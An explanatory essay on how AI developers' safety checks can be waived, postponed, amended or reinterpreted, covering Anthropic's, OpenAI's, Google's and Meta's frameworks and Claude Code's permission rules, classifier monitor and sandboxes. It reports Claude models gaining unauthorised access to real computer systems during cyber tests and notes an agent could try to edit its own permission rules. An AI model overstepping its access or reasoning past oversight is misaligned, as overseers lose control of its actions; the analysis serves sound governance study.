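# When those subject to oversight can pause or override their own evaluations

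## Who is being checked, and the ways a check can be set aside

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities. When a model works as an agent, writing code and running commands on somebody's computer, other software limits what it may do, and a person or a second program watches it. The party being checked, or somebody with a stake in the result, can sometimes skip, delay or rewrite any of these checks, or ignore the result.

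Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report on its own systems every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, sets out the procedure, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two ordinarily make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore approves the risk report on his own company's product. Even so, in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their makers' intentions) in high-stakes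 settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raises the same problem on a single laptop. Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of permission rules. Deny rules block an action, ask rules make the program stop for a person's consent, and allow rules let the action through. The rules sit in settings files, some of them in a folder inside the project that the agent is editing, so the agent could try to edit its own rules. Anthropic treats that folder as a protected path, and depending on the permission mode, a person or a second AI model reviews any attempt to write there. The user can also permit such edits for the rest of a session. One mode skips the permission prompts even for protected paths, though an administrator can block that mode.

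### The parts of a check

In both cases, the overseen party is the person, company or AI system whose conduct or product is being checked. On the corporate side, this is a frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's RSP, is the company's published rules for testing its models and deciding whether their risks are acceptable.

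OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's capacity to improve itself. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. The company bases these safety decisions partly on evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations.

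An evaluation takes place at a chosen moment, while a monitor is a person or program that watches a system in use and can flag or stop what it does. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the monitor is a separate AI model, called the classifier, that reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and merging code that no human has approved.

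An agent consists of a language model, which proposes actions, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and enforces its permissions. Anthropic notes that a written instruction can shape what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the scaffold permits. Permissions determine whether the agent has to ask before it acts. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, even when an action has been approved. If a tired user approves a bad command, the permission system won't stop it, but the sandbox may still limit the damage.

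### Six overrides of one release

An override is any act that stops a check from having its normal effect. Overrides differ in what they leave behind. In an invented example, a company plans to release a model named Heron on March 1. The company's safety framework requires a biology evaluation of every "new model" before release, and a model that scores above 60% cannot be released without extra safeguards, which are not ready. Staff already use Heron as an agent inside the company, with a monitor reviewing its actions.

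| Override | What the managers do | What they know on March 1 | What applies to the next model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waive the test | Exempt Heron from the evaluation | No score | The same test and threshold |
| Postpone the test | Release Heron now and run the evaluation in April | No score yet | The same test and threshold |
| Switch off the monitor | Disable it because it slows staff down | The test score, but little about what Heron did in the meantime | The monitor, if somebody turns it back on |
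| Change the threshold | Raise it from 60% to 70% | A score of 65%, which now passes | The new threshold |
| Read the rule narrowly | Decide that Heron is an update to an older model, so not a "new model" | No score | The same wording, plus a precedent |
| Accept the result and proceed | Release Heron without the extra safeguards | A score of 65%, which fails | The same test and threshold |

A waiver is permission not to meet a requirement in one case, while the requirement stays in force. An amendment, such as the new 70% threshold, changes the requirement for all later cases. Claude Code offers users a small-scale version of this choice when it asks whether it may run a command. Answering "yes" covers that one action, while "yes, and don't ask again" can save a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project.

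Amendments often have respectable reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals that trigger a comprehensive assessment from three to six months of accumulated improvements to a model after its initial training. It explained that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That may well be right, but Anthropic was relaxing a timetable that applied to itself, and an outsider would want to know whether a test was about to fall due.

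In practice, the rows overlap. A postponement with no new date is hard to tell from a waiver, and a narrow reading that managers repeat for every model works like an unpublished amendment. Unlike a waiver or a narrow reading, accepting a bad result at least leaves a number on file, so a board member or a regulator can ask why the company went ahead with 65%.

Some decisions to proceed follow the check rather than override it. Suppose the Heron framework let managers release a high-scoring model once they judged that the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) was low enough. Managers who installed safeguards, made that judgment and released the model would be using the check as written, even if they judged badly.

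### Having a stake in the result

A check implicates someone when they could lose money, standing, time or freedom to act because of its result. Whether someone is implicated depends on their position, not their character.

A chief executive can easily see the time and money lost to safety choices. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. That is a large part of any lead, since US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei also maintains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is an interested party's account of its own record, but it still confirms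 that safety choices involve such losses.

Delaying a release doesn't always lower a company's share price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose roughly 7% at the market's opening after the announcement. One morning's trading cannot establish that investors reward caution. But anyone who holds the stock and also decides on delays has a financial stake in the decision, whichever way the price moves.

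Reputation becomes a concern when a new finding contradicts an old one. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report downgraded a verdict from its February report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). People who signed off on the earlier verdict have to put their names to its correction, which is awkward even if nobody did anything wrong.

An agent can lose freedom to act, though it has no salary or reputation to lose. If the scaffold blocks a command, the task may stay unfinished, whether or not the model has anything like wants of its own. The user also has a stake, because each permission prompt takes a little time, and the user can often choose a mode with fewer prompts.

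Anthropic applies a version of this test to outsiders. Under the RSP, an organisation that reviews a Risk Report may have no financial interest in the company, and the individual reviewers may have neither a financial interest nor close personal ties to anyone there. No employee could meet that standard, so the people who ordinarily give final approval to the report could not serve as its outside reviewers. Independence also requires more than the absence of financial ties. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the evaluation group METR's outside review of its August report, though it redacted nothing.

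None of this requires bad faith. A manager can sincerely believe that Heron is only an update, especially when a launch depends on it. Models seem to do something similar. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had intentionally removed the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic gave this diagnosis before finishing its in-depth analysis, so it may change. If this diagnosis holds, the models did not need a plan to defeat oversight, because they could reason their way past it while pursuing a task.

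Accidents can have the same effect. Anthropic also announced in that statement that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Such controls work the same way whether an employee is careless or dishonest, which is a practical reason to look at people's positions before their motives. Claude Code has a comparable feature in auto mode. If a user tells the agent to wait for review before deploying, the classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block deployment until the user lifts the instruction. Anthropic specifies that the agent's own judgment that the condition has been met does not count. The scaffold can still drop the instruction when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

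### Four questions about any check

To find out whether an overseen party can clear itself, it helps to ask:

1. Who does the work?
2. Who tests it?
3. Who decides what to do about the result?
4. Who can change the rules or the tools?

For an Anthropic Risk Report, the company's technical teams build the models, its internal experts assess them, and the chief executive and the RSO decide on the result. The same two people propose changes to the RSP, which the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has certain rights of approval, briefing and review under the policy. The RSO also makes the judgment calls on what the policy means. Nobody holds all four roles of building, assessing, deciding and making the rules, but the people who decide on a result also help shape the policy behind it.

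In Claude Code, the agent does the work, and the user or the classifier reviews an action and decides whether to allow it, often in a single step. Users can edit their own rules, but they cannot override any managed settings that their organisation's administrators impose. Anthropic controls the scaffold for everyone.

The word "tools" in the fourth question matters because a check can change even when its rules don't. Whoever maintains the scoring program for Heron's biology test could turn a 65 into a 58 by altering how it grades partial answers, without changing the 60% threshold. AI systems can also be part of the answer to more than one question. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, so a Claude model helped examine an argument about the safety of Claude models.

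### Pausing the work and pausing the check

"Pause" can refer to stopping the work or stopping the check on it. Heron's managers pause the work if they hold the release until April so that the evaluation can finish. If they release in March and test in April, they pause the check. Both involve a one-month delay, but pausing the work burdens the company, while pausing the check puts those the test was meant to protect at risk.

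Anthropic's six-week delay paused work. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it and that the time would go mainly to protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and improving its alignment. Nolan reported that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also plans an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research on making later models more capable. OpenAI's framework is more drastic. If a model reaches a Critical level for which OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards, the framework requires the company to "halt further development". A pause only allows time for a check, which someone must still carry out, and Anthropic itself judges whether its six weeks were enough.

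The opposite happened with some of Anthropic's biological safeguards, where work continued without the check. Constantin reported that over 11 months, contractors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while the filters for bioweapons content were off. Running the filters on saved conversations later might show what they would have caught, but it could not block answers that contractors had already received.

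Coding agents face the same choice many times an hour, and the scaffold's designers have to decide in advance what happens when a check returns no result. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's servers can review an action in place of the classifier request that Claude Code would otherwise send. If a server reviewing the session returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, and the work stops until the check is working again. In the mode that skips permission prompts, most actions run immediately without review. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host computer.

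## Who makes the final decision on a model's risk

Once testing is finished at a large AI developer, one of the company's executives usually decides whether the model can be released. Advisers, directors and, at Anthropic, outside trustees also take part. Companies often call these roles "oversight" or "review", but an adviser whom the chief executive can ignore has much less power than a trustee whose consent the chief executive needs.

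### Four powers over a release

Suppose Heron, the invented model that scored 65% on its biology test, now has its extra safeguards. Someone has to judge whether they are good enough.

A decision-maker is free to reject advice. Written advice can still have some influence, because an executive who releases Heron against it will be on record as having been warned.

The power to block a release is strong if the release needs somebody's consent, and weak if somebody may only step in to stop it. The two lead to different outcomes when nobody acts. If the directors haven't met, Heron is not released when it needs their consent, but is released on schedule when they only have a right to object.

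The power to reverse a decision works as well as a block if the directors use it before launch. After launch, a company that runs Heron on its own servers can still withdraw it, but cannot take back the answers users have already received. If the company has published the model's weights, other people will have copies, and a reversal achieves little.

Accepting the residual risk means deciding that it is tolerable, which is different from estimating it. Even if Heron's testers all put the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000, someone would still have to decide whether that is low enough, and expertise in biology doesn't settle that question. It also matters who would suffer the accident, because an AI executive accepts the risk largely on behalf of strangers, unlike a business owner who bears much of the loss from a bad investment.

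### Anthropic: two executives decide, then tell the Board

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accept the residual risk when they approve a Risk Report. They receive the report along with critical staff comments on the draft, which the drafters may use to improve it. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outside experts for comments. After approving the report, the two executives promptly send it, their decision and the staff comments to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

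Staff can therefore advise on the decision. Sending their comments along with the report protects that role a little, since the executives see the criticism itself and not only a draft that may have incorporated it. The Board and the trust also see the criticism, but only after the decision, which ordinarily does not require their agreement. The RSP has no clause for reversing the decision, so a Board that disagreed would have to rely on its general authority over the company.

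The RSP also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. On a natural reading both must agree, so either could block a release. The RSO's approval is a stronger check the more independent the RSO is. Anthropic describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff", and the policy gives the RSO no special protection against dismissal. An RSO may well oppose the chief executive anyway, but the policy does little to make that easier.

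This procedure governs Risk Reports, and Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new model. If, between reports, it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The RSO's duties include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. When Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable, but by then the model may have been in use for months. Anthropic regularly briefs the LTBT on training, tests and safeguards, so the trustees may hear of such a decision sooner, though the RSP doesn't require the company to wait for their response.

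The one exception is for decisions in which "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role, meaning the argument that a company's own models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing models create a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe and that Heron would raise it to 2.1%. Heron's makers could argue that holding it back would barely reduce the risk. They might be right about Heron, but if ten companies each added a tenth of a percentage point on the same reasoning, the yearly chance would rise to 3%.

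When a decision to go ahead relies heavily on this argument, the Board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which gives each of them the strong form of blocking power. This is the only case in which the RSP requires either body's consent to a judgment about a model's risk.

But someone must first decide whether marginal risk has played a "major role". If the RSO, who interprets the policy, concluded that the argument had played only a supporting role, the decision would stay with the two executives. The Board and the trust could dispute that reading when they received the report, but the executives would already have approved it.

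The Board overlaps with management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists chief executive Dario Amodei as a director and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as the Board's chair. The RSP doesn't require either of them to abstain when the Board votes on a report that the chief executive has already approved.

The trust is further removed, since its members are independent of management and investors, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. In October 2026 they were Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the heads of a global health organisation and a national security think tank. One seat was vacant because its holder, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. So even a trustee with no financial interest in the company can later become an employee.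 The trustees have varied experience, but an approval that depends on how much one model adds to the risk from others would require them to rely on specialists, many of whom work for Anthropic.

Outside the RSP, the trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the Board. It could therefore replace directors who tolerated a reckless release, though probably not in time to stop it. The co-founders hold a different special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. If he is right, the trust's power over directors would be weakest in a dispute with both the founders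 and the employees.

### OpenAI: an advisory group that cannot hold up a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a model in two stages. Before release, staff run automated tests on every model that the Preparedness Framework covers and send the SAG the results in a "Capabilities Report". The SAG decides whether the model has reached a High or Critical threshold, or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities. Staff also compile a "Safeguards Report" on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI wants the group's further demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

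The SAG has more than an advisory role on some preliminary matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If Heron's managers at such a company called Heron a mere update, the SAG could disagree and bring it under the framework.

The SAG's role in the release itself is only advisory. "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to deploy the model and accepts any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who often recommended delay, and the framework doesn't require it to give a reason.

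Leadership can even decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI explains that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The clause addresses a real problem, because an advisory group could delay a release indefinitely by never finishing its review, without having to recommend against it. A deadline of, say, ten working days would also prevent this, but leadership would still have to hear the SAG's advice before deciding, which OpenAI's clause does not require.

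The framework requires safeguards for High-level models, which limits what leadership may decide. But leadership also makes the final decision on whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so how strict the limit is depends on how leadership interprets "sufficiently".

OpenAI's Board can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course, which could include holding back a release. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports and information. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, along with the full Board, had the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

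This is the weak form of blocking power. Leadership doesn't have to wait for the committee's consent, so the directors must learn of a problem early enough to intervene. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", but the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a decision and no minimum gap between that decision and the launch. If leadership approved Heron on Monday morning and released it that afternoon, the Board could reverse the decision only by withdrawing a model the public already had.

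OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It keeps the existing decision-making chain and refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details, but it covers a wider range of harms. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document also covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses, so someone at OpenAI must also decide whether to accept the residual risk of much smaller disasters.

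The company also commits to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that justification stop holding. This could make the power to reverse a decision more useful. Suppose the justification for Heron were that its filter caught at least 95% of dangerous requests in testing. If a later test showed 80%, a director could cite that result as a specific reason to reopen the decision, without having to argue about risk in general.

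For the European Union, a second board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for overseeing these risks. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to get that board's consent before each release.

### Google and Meta

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, Google automatically deems a model's risk acceptable if an assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the framework's listed capability levels. If a model has reached a level for misuse, Google must judge whether safeguards have reduced the residual risk of an external release to an acceptable level. Google considers, among other things, whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then probably add little risk. Much the same reasoning triggers the additional approvals at Anthropic, but Google's rules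 for accepting risk don't require additional approval when Google relies on it.

Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Whoever performs that function then accepts a risk that hasn't been measured in the usual way. This may be reasonable for a dozen testers under contract, but it would be much harder to defend for a thousand.

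Google (2026), in an update on its responsible AI work, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The forum can block any release that needs its approval, which is a block in the strong form, but the forum is internal to the company. Google also has an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes the update overall but calls its new governance section thin. Its main complaint on this point is that Google still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

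Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more specific about who decides. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first assign the model a risk level, based on tests run without its safeguards. That level determines which security measures Meta must put in place before it can consider deployment. Research or product teams then review the residual risk, with a wider group of reviewers if needed. Afterwards, the Chief AI Officer or the director can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

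In another passage, Meta makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. It is unclear from the two passages whether the director can approve a release alone. Since the director works under the Chief AI Officer, this may not matter much in a dispute between them. It matters more that the same two people set the level of protection a model needs and then decide whether the model has met it. Meta also requires a risk review of new launches across the company to verify beforehand that safeguards are in place. Its Board of Directors oversees product and regulatory compliance, but Meta doesn't require the Board's approval for individual releases.

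The timing of these powers matters because Meta publishes the weights of some models. If a director first hears about the decision on such a model after publication, they can reverse almost nothing.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides and accepts the residual risk | Who else can block beforehand | Who can reverse afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and critics, usually some outside experts | The chief executive and the RSO | The Board and the LTBT, if marginal risk plays a major role | The Board, under its general authority and not a clause of the RSP |
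| OpenAI | The SAG | The chief executive or a designated person | The Board, if it steps in before launch | The Board |
| Google | Internal and external experts, as needed | The Launch Review forum approves releases | An internal forum already holds the power of approval | The AGI Futures Council complements the launch reviews, with no specific power of reversal in Google's account of it |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The company-wide launch review verifies safeguards | The Board has general oversight |

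A company's directors usually have some authority over its executives, whatever its safety framework provides. A determined board could therefore do more than the table shows. The table is a better guide to what ordinarily happens when a release is due soon and the directors are busy with other things.

### The case for leaving the decision to executives

A defender of these arrangements could argue that a decision about risk needs one accountable person with the fullest information, and that it often has to be made fast. On this view, executives should decide because they meet these conditions better than directors or trustees do.

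The argument from accountability has some merit. If a committee of twelve approves a release that goes badly wrong, each member can blame the other eleven. When a chief executive makes the decision, the directors know whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. OpenAI's procedure fits this reasoning fairly well, although the chief executive can designate someone else to decide, which makes accountability less clear.

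But this kind of accountability comes only after the harm. Dismissing an executive would not help the thousands of people killed or injured in a disaster on OpenAI's scale, most of whom would have had no say in the executive's appointment. The threat of later punishment may be enough to make managers careful about harms that their company can compensate, but it is a poor substitute for a check beforehand when no company could pay for the damage. Requiring a second person's consent also does not remove the first person's responsibility. When Anthropic's exception applies, the chief executive and the RSO still have to answer for the report they put before the Board and the trust.

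Executives can talk to the people who ran the tests, and they know about security weaknesses that the company would never publish. A trustee with another full-time job starts with much less information. A defender of leaving the decision to executives could add that a partly informed trustee might veto a harmless model or let a harmful one through.

Much of this gap in understanding between executives and directors comes from the procedure. Anthropic already sends the report and the internal criticism to its Board and its trust, ordinarily after the decision, and it could send the same documents a few weeks earlier. The company also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so secrecy alone can hardly justify giving it to directors late. Executives would still understand the material better, but they too depend on specialists for most of it.

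Some of the things executives know best, such as what each week of delay will cost, also give them a stake in the decision. Giving the Board more documents wouldn't fully solve this, because executives oversee the people who write them. A director who can block a release but hears only management's account of it has less power than the rules suggest. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review of an earlier version of the RSP by the research organisation GovAI, found the new Risk Reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

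The need for speed is the hardest premise to dismiss. OpenAI reports that it can develop and deploy better models more often than ever, while boards meet infrequently. Anthropic's RSP adds that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, the world could be slightly less safe if a board took six weeks to approve a well-protected model.

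Anthropic asks for the Board's and the trust's consent when a decision depends heavily on what competitors are doing, which is probably when the pressure to hurry is greatest. This weakens the claim that executives must decide alone because there is no time to ask anyone else. Either the company thinks the two bodies can act fast enough, or it thinks the decision is worth the wait.

Emergencies don't justify letting a single executive approve a release either, because the urgent decision is usually to stop. OpenAI has a fast track for cases where a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can process its report urgently, and its chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response. A single executive should be able to withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for approval. Releases are rarely as urgent, with exceptions such as an update that fixes a serious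 flaw in a model already in use. A board could authorise such updates in advance.

Another objection to giving outsiders a veto doesn't depend on any of the three premises. People who can only block a model may do so too often, because they will take some of the blame if a model they approved causes harm, but few will blame them if a delay prevents a medical discovery. This is a good reason to keep the consent requirement narrow and to choose people whose duty includes considering the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. It is a weaker reason to have no such requirement, since executives have an incentive to approve models too readily.

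The case for executive authority is therefore much stronger for stopping a release than for starting one. A company could let either the chief executive or the safety officer halt a release at once, and require outside consent only for models that have crossed a serious danger threshold. Anthropic has a procedure for obtaining that consent, but uses it only when the argument for release relies on marginal risk. Two executives could still approve a model far more dangerous than any before it, as long as they didn't justify the release by what other companies were doing.

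## Changing or reinterpreting a rule instead of breaking it

A company that expects a release to break one of its own safety rules can sometimes change or reinterpret the rule. The release then complies with the policy, and the company doesn't have to explain a violation. But companies also revise rules because they have learned something, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

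### Amendment, interpretation and waiver

Suppose again that Heron has scored 65%, above the 60% limit, and that its extra safeguards aren't ready.

The managers could amend the rule by raising the limit for all models, or waive it for Heron alone. They could also interpret the rule, keeping its wording but settling what it means in a particular case. For example, they might decide that "score" means the average of several runs, and that Heron's average is 59%.

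Waiving the rule means admitting that it covers Heron and that Heron fails it. An amendment or a convenient interpretation requires no such admission, so a company that cares about its record has a reason to prefer one of those. An interpretation is also easier to arrange. At Anthropic, the RSO can interpret the policy alone, while an amendment needs the Board's approval. Some interpretation is unavoidable, because nobody who drafts a framework can foresee every case. A fair way to check an interpretation is to ask whether someone who didn't know Heron's results would have chosen it.

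### A test for amendments

An amendment works as an override when a decision that would have failed the old rule passes under the new one. Outsiders often can't tell whether a pending decision would have failed, because the company holds the evaluation results, so they have to judge by when the rule was changed and who changed it.

Changing a rule one week before a launch is more suspicious than changing it one year before. But "pending" must also cover decisions that the company can see coming. If Heron's makers forecast in spring that their autumn model will score 75%, and immediately raise the limit to 80%, the change is still suspicious despite its early date.

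A rule change can be judged partly by who proposes it and who approves it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need the Trust's consent. Earlier versions also required the Board's approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the amendments. They also ordinarily approve Risk Reports, so they have a stake in almost any amendment, and the Board is a partly independent check on them. Because these roles hardly vary from one amendment to the next, suspicious amendments have to be distinguished from harmless ones by their timing and by what happens to pending decisions.

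Anthropic has published nine versions of the RSP, five of them in less than five months of 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a reasoned case for each model; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
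| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the commitment to hold back without adequate safeguards; introduced Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the LTBT request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
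| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for analyses between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose redactions; guaranteed the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Some of these changes bind Anthropic more tightly, as version 3.2 does. Others loosen a rule in one respect and tighten it in another. The weapons threshold in version 3.3 is narrower in that it now covers only models that can stand in for scarce human experts. But it is broader in that it covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, where version 3.0 required damage "far beyond" that.

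### October 2024: the Board stops approving tests in advance

Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic specified its tests beforehand and the Board approved them. Version 2.0 instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. Anthropic explains in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold, because the science of testing could not support such a precise number.

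Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy also changed what happened when a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Reaching that threshold had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but under the new version it triggered more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Critics had already objected that Anthropic treated the threshold as a mere warning line in its May 2024 evaluation report. They argued that if the company thought the threshold was too low, it should amend the policy openly, which it did in October.

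The timing of the rule change is somewhat suspicious. Anthropic had just disclosed several small failures to comply with the old rules, some of which the new version relaxed, and it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet one week after the change. Still, there is no clear sign that the upgraded model would have failed the old tests.

The more lasting effect was to give staff more control over the tests. If a board approves Heron's test and its 60% limit in January, the directors will notice if someone wants a different test in March. When staff make an affirmative case, they choose the tests and explain in the same document why the results are reassuring. It also becomes harder to show that a later amendment rescued a failing model, because there may be no fixed limit for the model to have missed.

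### May 2025: fewer insiders to guard against

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it promised to stop. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A skilled engineer who steals a model for money, with no government involved, would now fall outside the standard.

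Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, on May 22, eight days after the change.

Anthropic described the amendment as a "minor revision" to a footnote. Its main biological scenario involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. Anthropic reasoned that a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, was more likely than theft to give them that access. It thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. For AI that automates research, the company worried mostly about the system sabotaging work inside Anthropic, which doesn't require theft.

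This amendment looks more like an override than any of Anthropic's others, because it loosened a standard days before the company first had to meet it for a new model. Anthropic has not conceded that Opus 4 would have failed the old wording, and the timing alone can't prove that it would have. But if the company's defences already covered these insiders, it gained little from making the change that week.

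The reasons may still be sound, but they don't seem to depend on anything Anthropic learned in May, which weakens them. The company could have drawn the line there from the start. In Anthropic's defense, people often find out what a clause demands only when they have to implement it. An engineer asked to protect a model from every skilled colleague will soon ask whether the protection is worth the trouble, and may conclude in good faith that it isn't.

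Six weeks earlier, version 2.1 had removed another commitment, which was to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It was close to developing ASL-3 models, so the commitment would soon have required it to define the ASL-4 evaluations.

### February 2026: the commitment to hold back

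Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

The commitment had never been unconditional. GovAI notes that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment as binding.

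Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

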